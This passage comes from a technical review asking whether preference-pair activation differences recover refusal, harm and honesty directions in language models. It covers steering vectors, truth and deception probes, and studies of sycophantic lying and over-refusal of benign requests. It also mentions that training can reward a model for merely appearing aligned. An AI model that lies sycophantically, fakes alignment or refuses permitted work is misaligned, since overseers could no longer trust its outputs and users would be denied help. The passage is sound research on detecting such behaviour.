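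This matters for preference data because annotators often penalise needless refusals. In a dataset with many pairs where the rejected response is a needless refusal, the refusal component might lie along BR minus BC, nearly perpendicular to the standard direction. The cosine could then be small even if the annotators' preference is strong.

HR minus HC resembles a safety preference pair because both sides involve harmful requests and only one side involves a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds its refusal vector from the same contrast, to reduce the influence of harmful input. There are still several differences from a preference pair:

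- The requests on the two sides are different. The harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder or better disguised than those it refuses, so some of the difference in harm remains.
- The researchers read the activations before the model replies, where a preference pair's difference is zero.
- The groups depend on what the model itself does, whereas annotators label preference pairs and the responses often come from other models.
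- Neither side contains a harmful response, so the $-w$ component is absent.

The first difference probably raises the cosine with the standard direction, and the other three probably make HR minus HC a more favourable case than real preference data. The values of 0.47 to 0.68 are therefore best treated as an optimistic guess for safety pairs.

### Refusing and complying with the same request

Two studies from 2026 hold the request fixed and vary the response. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs, each containing a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless question. These have the same form as preference pairs, although nobody stated a preference. The team compared these pairs with 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

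They extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set and tested how well these controlled refusal. One direction from the request contrast was enough to control safety refusals in both models, and adding more helped little. Even five directions from the response contrast did not control refusal reliably. In Llama they did not suppress it, and in Qwen they made the text less coherent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside safety contexts has a more complex geometry. Token position could also explain the result, because they measure the response contrast at the last token of a finished answer, when the model no longer has to choose whether to refuse. Ye and colleagues found that this position generally gives poor steering vectors.

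Another result from Wang and colleagues does not have this problem. The directions from the request contrast had little effect when the model was told to refuse everything and then asked a harmless question. This is reasonable evidence that the standard direction misses some refusals, though they do not report a cosine between the directions from their two contrasts.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, come closest to a direct test. They collected refusing and complying responses to 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, then trained a steering vector on these pairs with a loss similar to DPO's. For a request $x$, let $y_r$ be the refusing response and $y_c$ the complying one. Training adjusts $v$ to minimise $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where

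$$\Delta = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_r|}\log p(y_r \mid x,\, h + \alpha v) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y_c|}\log p(y_c \mid x,\, h + \alpha v)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so a longer response gets no automatic advantage. The weight $\beta^{+}$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns much lower likelihood to the refusal than to the complying response.

They compared this vector with the standard harmful-minus-harmless one and with a third vector, trained only to make target responses more likely. The pairwise cosines among the three ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, so the cosine between the preference-trained vector and the standard one lies somewhere in that range. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3,072 dimensions, a cosine of 0.10 is more than five standard deviations above the mean for random directions. But even at 0.42, over 80% of each vector's squared length is perpendicular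 to the other.

The three vectors nevertheless had similar effects. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B refused at most 1% of the harmless test requests without steering and at least 97% with any of the vectors.

Cheng and colleagues also traced how each vector produces its effect by looking for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that reproduces most of the change in the model's output. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. At least about 90% of a smaller circuit for one vector was also in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

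This is good evidence that the vectors act through the same components, but those components may not be specific to one concept of refusal. Any vector that makes a model write "I cannot" must eventually act through the components that produce those words. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal. Steering toward a different behaviour and comparing its circuit with the refusal circuit would show how much of the overlap is general.

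The paper also compares the vectors by working out what each attention head adds to the residual stream because of the steering vector, then matching that to words in the model's vocabulary. In Gemma, one head's contribution matched words close in meaning to "forbidden" for all three vectors. In later layers, the standard and preference-trained vectors shared heads linked to harm-related words, but the third vector did not. This hints that refusing and complying responses contain some of the same harm-related information as the standard contrast.

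A plain chosen-minus-rejected vector could still behave differently, because a trained vector doesn't have to resemble the average difference, as with BiPO. The training data were also unusually clean, since the responses in a pair differed mainly in refusal. The comparison was not fully independent either, because Cheng and colleagues used the standard vector to help generate the complying responses to harmful requests.

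### Several directions, similar behaviour

If many directions can make a model refuse, preference pairs might recover a valid refusal direction that isn't the standard one. The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* vary widely in similarity. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, while the directions for a general set of harmful requests and for incomplete requests have a cosine of only 0.13.

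Yet steering with different directions in the study led to similar trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. For example, the direction for help with crimes has a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. The first made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of benign ones at a strength of 30. The second gave nearly the same result, 100% and 66%, at a strength of 60. Their effects were quite different at equal strength, which is another reason to compare vectors over a range of strengths.

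The wording of the refusals also differed. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's limitations, such as having no body. Along the direction for help with crimes, 88% cited safety or ethics. A test of a preference vector therefore needs to examine the wording of the refusals it produces as well as their number. In the landlord example, a vector that fully captured the chosen response would encourage refusals that suggest a legal alternative.

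Perpendicular directions can also interact. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds refusal directions by optimisation, including some perpendicular to the standard one. Intervening on these strongly changed how far the model's activations pointed along the standard direction. A chosen-minus-rejected vector with a cosine of zero with the standard direction could therefore still affect refusal by changing activations along that direction in later layers.

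The number of refusal directions in a model may depend on its training data. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training on refusals that start with the same few tokens tends to produce a nearly one-dimensional representation of refusal, and more varied openings can spread it over more directions. If so, activation differences from the same preference pairs could match the standard refusal direction well in one model and poorly in another, depending on the refusals each was trained on.

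*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) measures the training shift, which is the change in a model's activations, after safety fine-tuning and after DPO. The shift lies mostly in a few directions. In later layers, the largest of these and the standard refusal direction both predict refusal accurately. This doesn't show that preference pairs recover the refusal direction, because two directions can both predict refusal without being similar, and because the training shift compares two models rather than two responses.

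### What a direct comparison would probably find

A rough prediction needs two numbers. Let $c_1$ be the cosine between the chosen-minus-rejected vector and the direction that separates refusing from complying responses, and let $c_2$ be the cosine between that direction and the standard refusal direction. If everything else in the chosen-minus-rejected vector is perpendicular to the standard direction, then

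$$\cos(\text{chosen-minus-rejected},\; \text{standard}) = c_1 c_2$$

The results from Cheng and colleagues and the HR minus HC contrast make a $c_2$ of 0.1 to 0.5 plausible. The earlier invented example gave a $c_1$ of 0.99 for prompts where refusal is at stake and 0.31 for a general dataset. The prediction is then about 0.1 to 0.5 for a dataset of pure safety pairs and 0.03 to 0.15 for a general one. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.03 is near the upper end of the range that random directions produce. The sign would also vary, since refusals are the chosen responses in some datasets and the rejected ones in others.

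The assumption that everything else is perpendicular to the refusal direction is doubtful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for traits other than refusal from multiple-choice questions, changing only the answer letter. Vectors for some traits, including sycophancy, pointed partly against the standard refusal direction, and others pointed partly along it. In five of six models, this alignment strongly predicted how steering affected safety. A preference for agreeable answers could therefore give a chosen-minus-rejected vector a negative refusal component, even if no response in the dataset is a refusal.

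The missing experiment would require few resources. A researcher could take the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF where the safer response refuses and the other complies, average the activation differences over response tokens, and compare the result with the standard refusal direction at the same layer. They would also need a refusal vector computed from response tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does something similar for models that reason before answering. It computes one refusal direction at the end of the prompt and another over the whole reasoning text.

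If the cosine were much higher with the response-token vector, token position would explain most of the gap. If it stayed low, the harmful text in the rejected responses would be a likely cause. Repeating the measurement on harmless questions, pairing a refusal with a helpful answer, would test this because neither response would contain anything harmful.

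## Do preference pairs recover a representation of harm?

Preference pairs about safety probably carry some information about harmful responses. Subtracting the rejected activations from the chosen ones mostly cancels the model's recognition that a request is harmful, which is what most published "harm directions" measure. There is no direct comparison using human preference data. The closest measurement uses refusals and harmful replies that a model wrote itself, and the cosine has an unexpected sign.

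### Harmful requests and harmful responses

The tenant who asks how to get into his landlord's locked office is making a harmful request, but the response to it can be harmless, like the small-claims advice, or harmful, like the instructions for forcing the lock. A harmful response can also follow an innocent request, for example if someone asks how to clean a bathroom and the model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

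In a preference pair, whatever depends only on the shared request cancels, while response harm can survive. But request harm cancels completely only if both responses carry it equally. A refusal is a reaction to a dangerous request, so the activations on its tokens may represent the danger more strongly than those on a cheerful set of instructions. With $r$, $w$ and $q$ again standing for the parts for refusing, harmful text and a harmful request, the difference between a refusal and a compliant response is roughly

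$$h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-) \approx r - w + (\lambda^+ - \lambda^-)\,q$$

where $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are how strongly the two responses carry the request's harmfulness.

### Do models represent harm separately from refusal?

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models represent harm and refusal along separate directions. If so, recovering one would not necessarily mean recovering the other. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the reply. Their main evidence comes from requests the model got wrong, either by accepting a harmful instruction or by refusing a harmless one.

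Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless instructions the model accepted. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the earlier token seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues also computed a harm direction as the difference of means at the earlier token, and found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

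Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so distinguishing them requires a test in which their effects would differ. One such test described what a user wanted and asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

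The result for the harm direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction, because the harm direction moved the answer away from a word associated with refusing. The refusal direction might simply promote the word "No". In an example from the same slides, adding the refusal direction to a question about making a bomb gives the answer "No". Unless the direction is just promoting that word, this answer would mean that the model had come to see bomb-making as harmless. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal. The reply conceded that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words.

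Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the steering test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the steering strength to that of a random direction.

The same paper extends the geometric result to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It derives a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests with closely matched wording, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly. At the end of the request, the two groups were 5.01 standard deviations apart, and the harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction taken from later in the text.

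This figure depends heavily on token position. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the end of the request, their cosine was 0.977. When the refusal direction came from the model's written reasoning instead, the cosine was 0.49. The 0.977 is close to circular, because harmful requests are mostly the ones the model refuses, so the two contrasts contain much the same examples. The 0.16 doesn't isolate the difference between the concepts either, because moving to another token can change a vector even when the concept stays the same. The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues studied are better evidence, because they separate harm from refusal at a single position.

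Separate directions can still be causally connected. In OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched harmful and harmless requests and measured how far the refusal signal moved. Swapping only the component along the harm direction produced about a third of the effect of a full swap. The harm direction therefore seems to be one input to refusal.

### What else is in a request-harm direction?

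A request-harm vector comes from comparing different requests, so it also picks up differences in their wording. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, projections onto the harm direction at the last instruction token depended on which token that was. A harm vector could therefore partly encode whether a request ends in a full stop or a question mark. This might also explain some of the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found, if their harmful and harmless instructions ended differently.

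Differences in vocabulary can also be mistaken for a representation of harm. In the exploratory report *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B by comparing harmful prompts with ordinary instructions. These directions separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even when the model was nearly untrained. Rewriting the test prompts in different words lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, the scores were high on the rewritten prompts too, so the finished model had learned something beyond word cues.

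Preference pairs avoid this problem because the request is identical on both sides. A low cosine between a chosen-minus-rejected vector and a published harm direction could therefore mean that the harm direction encodes wording that cancels out in the pairs. Maruyama and Pace also found that the directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final model were very similar. We would expect this if preference pairs contain little information about request harm, though other explanations are possible.

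Harm may also involve several directions. Maruyama and Pace found that the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from the one for harm in general, while violence was much closer to it. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harm directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. If response harm behaves the same way, averaging over a mixed dataset will weaken it. Suppose that seven equally common categories have harm directions of length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between any two. The length of their average is

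$$\sqrt{\frac{1+6c}{7}}$$

With $c = 0.5$ this is 0.76, and with $c = 0.95$ it is 0.98. Averaging would therefore remove about a quarter of the harm component but almost none of a refusal component that is nearly the same in every category.

### Harm and refusal in the response

Most of this evidence comes from prompt tokens, where a preference pair's difference is zero. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also computed directions from responses, using the average activation over the first 32 response tokens. Their two vectors, before rescaling to length 1, are

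$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{refusal}}$ is the average over refusals of harmful requests, $\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average over harmful replies to the same requests, and $\bar h_{\text{benign}}$ is the average over ordinary replies to harmless requests. They obtained the harmful replies by removing the standard refusal direction from the model. Their response-side "refusal" vector is therefore the one that safety preference pairs would give if the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. The table gives its cosine with their response-side harm vector.

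| Model | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.69 |

One would expect these cosines to be negative, because the harmful average is added in one vector and subtracted in the other. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be -0.5. A positive cosine means that refusals lie even further along the harm direction than harmful replies do. For example, suppose the first axis is harm and the second is refusing, with the benign average at (0, 0), the harmful one at (1, 0) and the refusals at (1.5, 1). The harm vector is then (1, 0), the refusal vector is (0.5, 1), and their cosine is 0.45, the same as in Llama at layer 12.

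The most likely reason is that $v_{\text{harm}}$ comes from comparing replies to different requests, so it includes the harmfulness of the request as well as that of the response. If activations on refusals represent the request's harmfulness more strongly than activations on compliant replies do, the $(\lambda^+ - \lambda^-)\,q$ term is positive and can outweigh the $-w$ term. A researcher who found a positive cosine between a preference vector and such a harm direction might then wrongly conclude that annotators preferred harmful responses. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same request, excluding refusals, would give a cleaner harm direction.

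The cosines also vary with depth, differently in the two models. In Llama, the harm and refusal directions from the prompt are closest at around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers. In Qwen, the cosine between these directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. But elsewhere the paper lists Qwen among the models where they are most entangled, which is hard to reconcile with such low figures. Layer 27 is nearly the last layer in Qwen but not in Llama, so the right-hand column of the table compares the models at different relative depths.

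Chua and colleagues also come close to making the missing comparison for refusal. In Qwen, the cosine between the standard refusal direction and the response-side vector was 0.10 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 27. Both values fall within the 0.1 to 0.5 range suggested by indirect evidence for pure safety pairs. Real preference data would probably give a lower cosine, because human-labelled pairs also differ in many other ways.

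### Using a safety vector to score preference pairs

*LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses a vector from response pairs to estimate how much safer one response is than the other, which a preference label doesn't record. The pairs were responses to harmful questions. The harmful responses came from a Llama 2 7B model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training, and the harmless ones came from refusal templates such as "I cannot answer that". Feng, Qin and colleagues averaged the difference in activations at the last response token and scaled the result to length 1 to get a safety vector $s$.

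For each pair in an existing preference dataset, they then computed

$$\mu_i = \left[h(x_i,y_i^+) - h(x_i,y_i^-)\right]\cdot s$$

They sorted these scores into ten equal-sized groups and gave the groups margins $m$ from 0.1 to 1. Finally, they trained reward models with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-) - m\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.34 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The reward model therefore learns to put more distance between responses that differ more along $s$.

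The tests used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and a second dataset, Safe-RLHF. The alternative method trained one or more extra reward models and used the average gap between their scores as the margin. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with using no margins, averaged over four reward models.

| Source of the margins | HH-RLHF, harmless part | Safe-RLHF | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|---|
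| Safety vector | +2.05 points | +2.34 points | 21 to 23 minutes |
| One extra reward model | +0.81 | +1.52 | 24 to 92 minutes |
| Three extra reward models | +1.89 | +2.62 | 72 to 276 minutes |

The vector did about as well as three extra reward models and took much less time. Its direction seems to matter. When Feng and colleagues used the whole distance between the two activations instead of the part along $s$, accuracy on Safe-RLHF fell by 0.8, 4.0 and 1.3 points in three of the four reward models. In two of those three, accuracy was lower than with no margins.

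However, when a 13-billion-parameter model supplied the activations, two of the four reward models did worse on Safe-RLHF than with no margins, and the average gain disappeared. Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger model was worse at recognising harmless responses.

It is also unclear how far $s$ measures harm. Every harmless example was a stock refusal, so the vector mixes harmlessness with refusing, brevity and template wording. In the landlord case, a bare "I cannot answer that" would probably score as safer than the small-claims advice, although neither is harmful. When Feng and colleagues used the resulting reward models to pick the best of several responses, the selected response was sometimes harmless but unrelated to the question.

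The method comes very close to comparing the two vectors directly. The average of the scores $\mu_i$ before grouping equals $\bar d \cdot s$, where $\bar d$ is the chosen-minus-rejected vector of the preference dataset. Dividing by the length of $\bar d$ would give the cosine between the two vectors. Feng and colleagues had the activations to compute this cosine, but the paper doesn't report it.

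### Data with separate labels for harm and helpfulness

Datasets that label harm separately are more useful here than those with only an overall preference. In *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They counted a question-answer pair as harmless only if the two together posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A dangerous question with a safe answer therefore counts as harmless, so the label describes harm in the response. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses 19 categories and adds three levels of severity.

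HH-RLHF is less suitable because its annotators only chose the less harmful of two responses. As *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) points out, the chosen response may still be harmful. Subtracting one harmful response's activations from another's would leave only a small harm component.

With two labels on the same texts, a researcher can compute two chosen-minus-rejected vectors. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the safer response is also the more helpful one. Let $A$ be the average difference, safer minus less safe, over those pairs, and $B$ the same average over the remaining pairs. Then

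$$d_{\text{harmless}} = aA + (1-a)B, \qquad d_{\text{helpful}} = aA - (1-a)B$$

If $aA$ and $(1-a)B$ are equally long, the two vectors are perpendicular, even though they come from the same responses. The vectors' sum is $2aA$ and their difference is $2(1-a)B$, so the two kinds of pairs are easy to separate. $A$ is the more promising place to look for response harm, because a bare refusal is seldom the more helpful response and refusing should therefore contribute less to $A$ than to $B$.

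No published work appears to compare these two vectors. The closest is by Liang and colleagues, who computed one weight difference for each label in PKU-SafeRLHF and added both to a starting model. Based on scores from two preference models, their method ranked first of five for helpfulness in all three models tested, and second or third for harmlessness. So the two weight differences probably don't just cancel each other out, but Liang and colleagues don't report the angle between them.

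Severity labels would allow a stricter test of any candidate harm vector. A researcher could leave out refusals, compare responses of similar helpfulness, and check whether projections onto the vector rise from minor to severe harm. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses suitable scales, rating harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and helpfulness separately. A vector that only detected refusals would fail the test because the test would include no refusals.

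## Do preference pairs recover a representation of honesty?

Preference pairs probably recover honesty less well than refusal or harm. Annotators can see whether a response refuses, but they often can't tell whether it is true, and they never see whether the writer believed it. As with refusal and harm, no study directly compares the two methods on ordinary preference data. The closest evidence comes from pairs that researchers built to differ in truthfulness, and even those produce directions that partly track other things, such as following instructions.

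### Truth, honesty and admitted uncertainty

Suppose the tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The legal limit is 21 days, but the model has learned "30 days". Answering "30 days" would be false but honest, while answering "21 days" in trying to mislead the tenant would be true but dishonest. Unlike either of these, the answer "I think 30 days, but check your local rules" expresses uncertainty.

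Truth probes contrast true and false statements, and inference-time intervention contrasts true and false answers to questions. Both target truth rather than honesty. Representation engineering contrasts instructions. Its best-known honesty direction comes from placing the same true statement $t$ after an instruction to be honest, $p^+$, and after one to be untruthful, $p^-$. A preference pair instead places two responses after the same prompt:

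$$h(p^+, t) - h(p^-, t) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)$$

The first difference mostly cancels the text and keeps the instruction, while the second cancels the prompt and keeps the text. The two vectors could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if every chosen response were honest and every rejected one were a lie.

None of these methods contrasts an admission of uncertainty with a confident guess. Sadeghi and Becker come closest by steering toward "I don't know".

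Another problem is that other models wrote many of the responses in preference data, while the activations come from the model that reads them. The reading model may represent a response as false, but it has no access to what the writer believed, so its activations can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Unless the model wrote the responses itself, we can expect the vector to contain at most a truth component.

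### Why preference labels are a weak contrast

Even the truth component depends on annotators recognising the true response. Suppose that one response in each pair is true and the other false, and that annotators can check the facts in 30% of pairs. They then choose the true response, and otherwise they choose the more confident one. If careful writers hedge, the true response might be the more confident one in only 40% of pairs. The win rates are

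$$q_{\text{true}} = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58, \qquad q_{\text{confident}} = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$$

An attribute's weight in the chosen-minus-rejected vector is proportional to $2q - 1$, where $q$ is how often annotators choose the response with that attribute over the one without it. This is 0.16 for truth and 0.64 for confidence, so if the model represents both equally strongly, the confidence component is four times as long as the truth component. If annotators could check only 10% of pairs, they would choose the true response 46% of the time, and the truth component would point towards falsehood.

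These numbers are invented, but some real results fit the pattern. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a preference direction that was closer to confidence than to any other concept they tested, including factuality. The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF for expressing uncertainty or deflecting also fits. However, that feature mixes honest hedging with evasion, and annotators may have objected only to the evasion.

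Findeis and colleagues found that LMArena voters favoured factually correct responses, though less strongly than well-formatted or long ones. According to *AntiPaSTO*, when evaluators can't tell honest outputs from deceptive ones, training rewards a model for appearing aligned. If so, preference labels would become a worse guide to honesty as models come to know more than their annotators.

### How well do truth directions transfer?

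A chosen-minus-rejected vector can only match "the" honesty direction if different ways of measuring honesty agree. Early results were mixed. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some truth probes failed on statements as simple as negations. Other researchers reported directions that also worked on negated statements. Wording can't explain their success, because in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the words was close to chance on most truth datasets. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated versions, it scored 0.35, worse than guessing, because negation reversed the word cues.

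*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test. It trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its original answer to match the opinion of a user who claims expertise. Such lying is a clear case of a model's output contradicting what the model represents as true, and annotators may reward it when they share the user's opinion.

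A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists even though training on one dataset may not find it. But the shared direction was not useful for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, domain-specific directions increased the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.05.

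Ying and colleagues also tested whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A version weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Some of its success follows from how it is defined, because if probe B comes from the test dataset and separates true from false almost perfectly, agreeing with probe B is nearly the same as getting the labels right. The correlation is still useful here because a chosen-minus-rejected vector and an honesty probe could have a low cosine but give similar scores to real text, so a researcher should report both the cosine and the correlation.

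Training may also have moved these directions apart. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The chat versions went through both SFT and preference training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

### True and false responses to the same prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a conspiracy theorist. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, so they had the same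 form as a preference pair.

A third test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 0 means that the probe almost always ranked false answers above true ones.

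| What the probe's training data contrast | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Truthful and dishonest responses to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

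The two instruction-based probes used the same source of statements and almost the same wording, but one used principal components and the other logistic regression. With a shared prompt, one still separated true from false answers, while the other fell slightly below chance. A probe's average score gap between true and false answers is the dot product of its direction with the average difference in their activations. That gap was probably close to zero for the weaker probe. A chosen-minus-rejected vector could therefore match one published honesty direction but not another, even if every chosen response were true.

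The fourth row is the closest to a preference pair about honesty. Its probe was trained on DolusChat, a dataset of almost 130,000 responses in which both responses in each pair share the same system prompt and user message. The probe separated new true and false answers well, which suggests that response pairs can recover a truth direction when their labels record truth. But it nearly always scored a wrong answer that followed instructions higher than a correct answer that didn't. In DolusChat, the truthful response repeats information from the system prompt and the dishonest one contradicts it, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt. Ordinary preference data would probably make this problem worse, because annotators reward following instructions for its own sake.

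The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Some of its training questions included an instruction to answer wrongly, which separated truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.98 with a shared prompt is better evidence, because those characters weren't in its training data. Removing these confounders may still not be enough. In Gemma 4 31B, another probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for known confounders but only 0.17 with a shared prompt.

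A deception probe can also detect length rather than deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transferred well between different ways of eliciting lies, with an average score of 0.873. Transfer between model families was more fragile after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the longer lying ones. Preference pairs often differ in length too, so any similarity between a deception direction and a chosen-minus-rejected vector would need to be checked with lengths matched.

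### Honest replies from the model itself

If a model writes both responses, the researcher can give it the facts and know when it departs from them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* does this in 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt tells the model that it made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. One version of the prompt ends with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. The honesty direction comes from activations averaged over the model's replies, so it is easier to compare with a chosen-minus-rejected vector than directions read from the prompt are.

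The direction transfers well to MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give to neutral prompts. The accompanying post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, reports that steering raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. However, at that setting the steered model won only about 9% of comparisons with the unsteered one on everyday instructions, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. With a gentler method, it won about 42% and its honesty score still rose to 75.5%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a large loss of quality.

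It is less clear that the direction represents honesty in general. Every honest reply in the training scenarios admits a mistake and every dishonest one hides it, so the direction may partly represent admitting mistakes. The post also reports that activations on ordinary answers lie near the boundary between honest and dishonest or on the dishonest side of it, even though those answers are not dishonest. We would expect this if the direction tracked admitting mistakes. Few ordinary preference pairs contain such admissions, so a low cosine with this direction would not show that the pairs lack information about truth.

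### SparseRM and preference pairs about truth

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, looked for SAE features in preference pairs whose labels record truth. They made about 2,500 pairs from TruthfulQA, with a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. They ran each answer through Gemma 2 9B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. For each feature $j$ they computed

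$$\nabla_j = (\text{share of chosen answers with } j \text{ active}) - (\text{share of rejected answers with } j \text{ active})$$

This is a chosen-minus-rejected difference in SAE features that ignores how strongly each feature is active. They kept the 128 features most typical of chosen answers and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. A small network then predicted which answer was correct from the projections of each activation onto the directions of these 256 features.

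The paper gives labels for four of the top ten features:

- wrong or untrue remarks
- negation or disagreement
- joking, kidding, pranks and fooling
- concluding or summarising statements

Liu and colleagues describe all four features as directly associated with judging whether a statement is correct, but only the first clearly is. The negation feature could come from the choice of questions, because TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions and a correct answer often denies something, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The summarising feature seems to be about style. Even the first label is ambiguous, because a feature for "untrue remarks" might be active on false text or on text that calls something else false. These two would have opposite signs here, since a correct answer that debunks a myth calls the myth false, and the list of labels doesn't show which side each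 feature came from.

The network's accuracy doesn't show what the features represent. Accuracy was 93.6% with the selected directions and 90.7% with random ones, so selecting features added only about 3 points. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, and 256 random projections apparently preserve most of the information the network uses. Information about which answer is correct must be spread widely through the activations, and a classifier can use it without relying on any feature that a person would call truth.

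So truth-labelled pairs recover something related to truth, mixed with the typical form of true answers in that dataset. They don't isolate honesty, because the labels depend on the facts rather than on what Gemma represents as true.

Honesty pairs may also differ from ordinary preference data in which side admits uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues prompted models to generate more pairs, one of their examples was a question about the square root of a banana. The correct answer was "I have no comment about the square root of banana" and the incorrect one was 42. Declining to answer is the chosen response here, whereas HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject responses that deflected. The component for admitted uncertainty could therefore have opposite signs in the two datasets.

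### Learning honesty from two words

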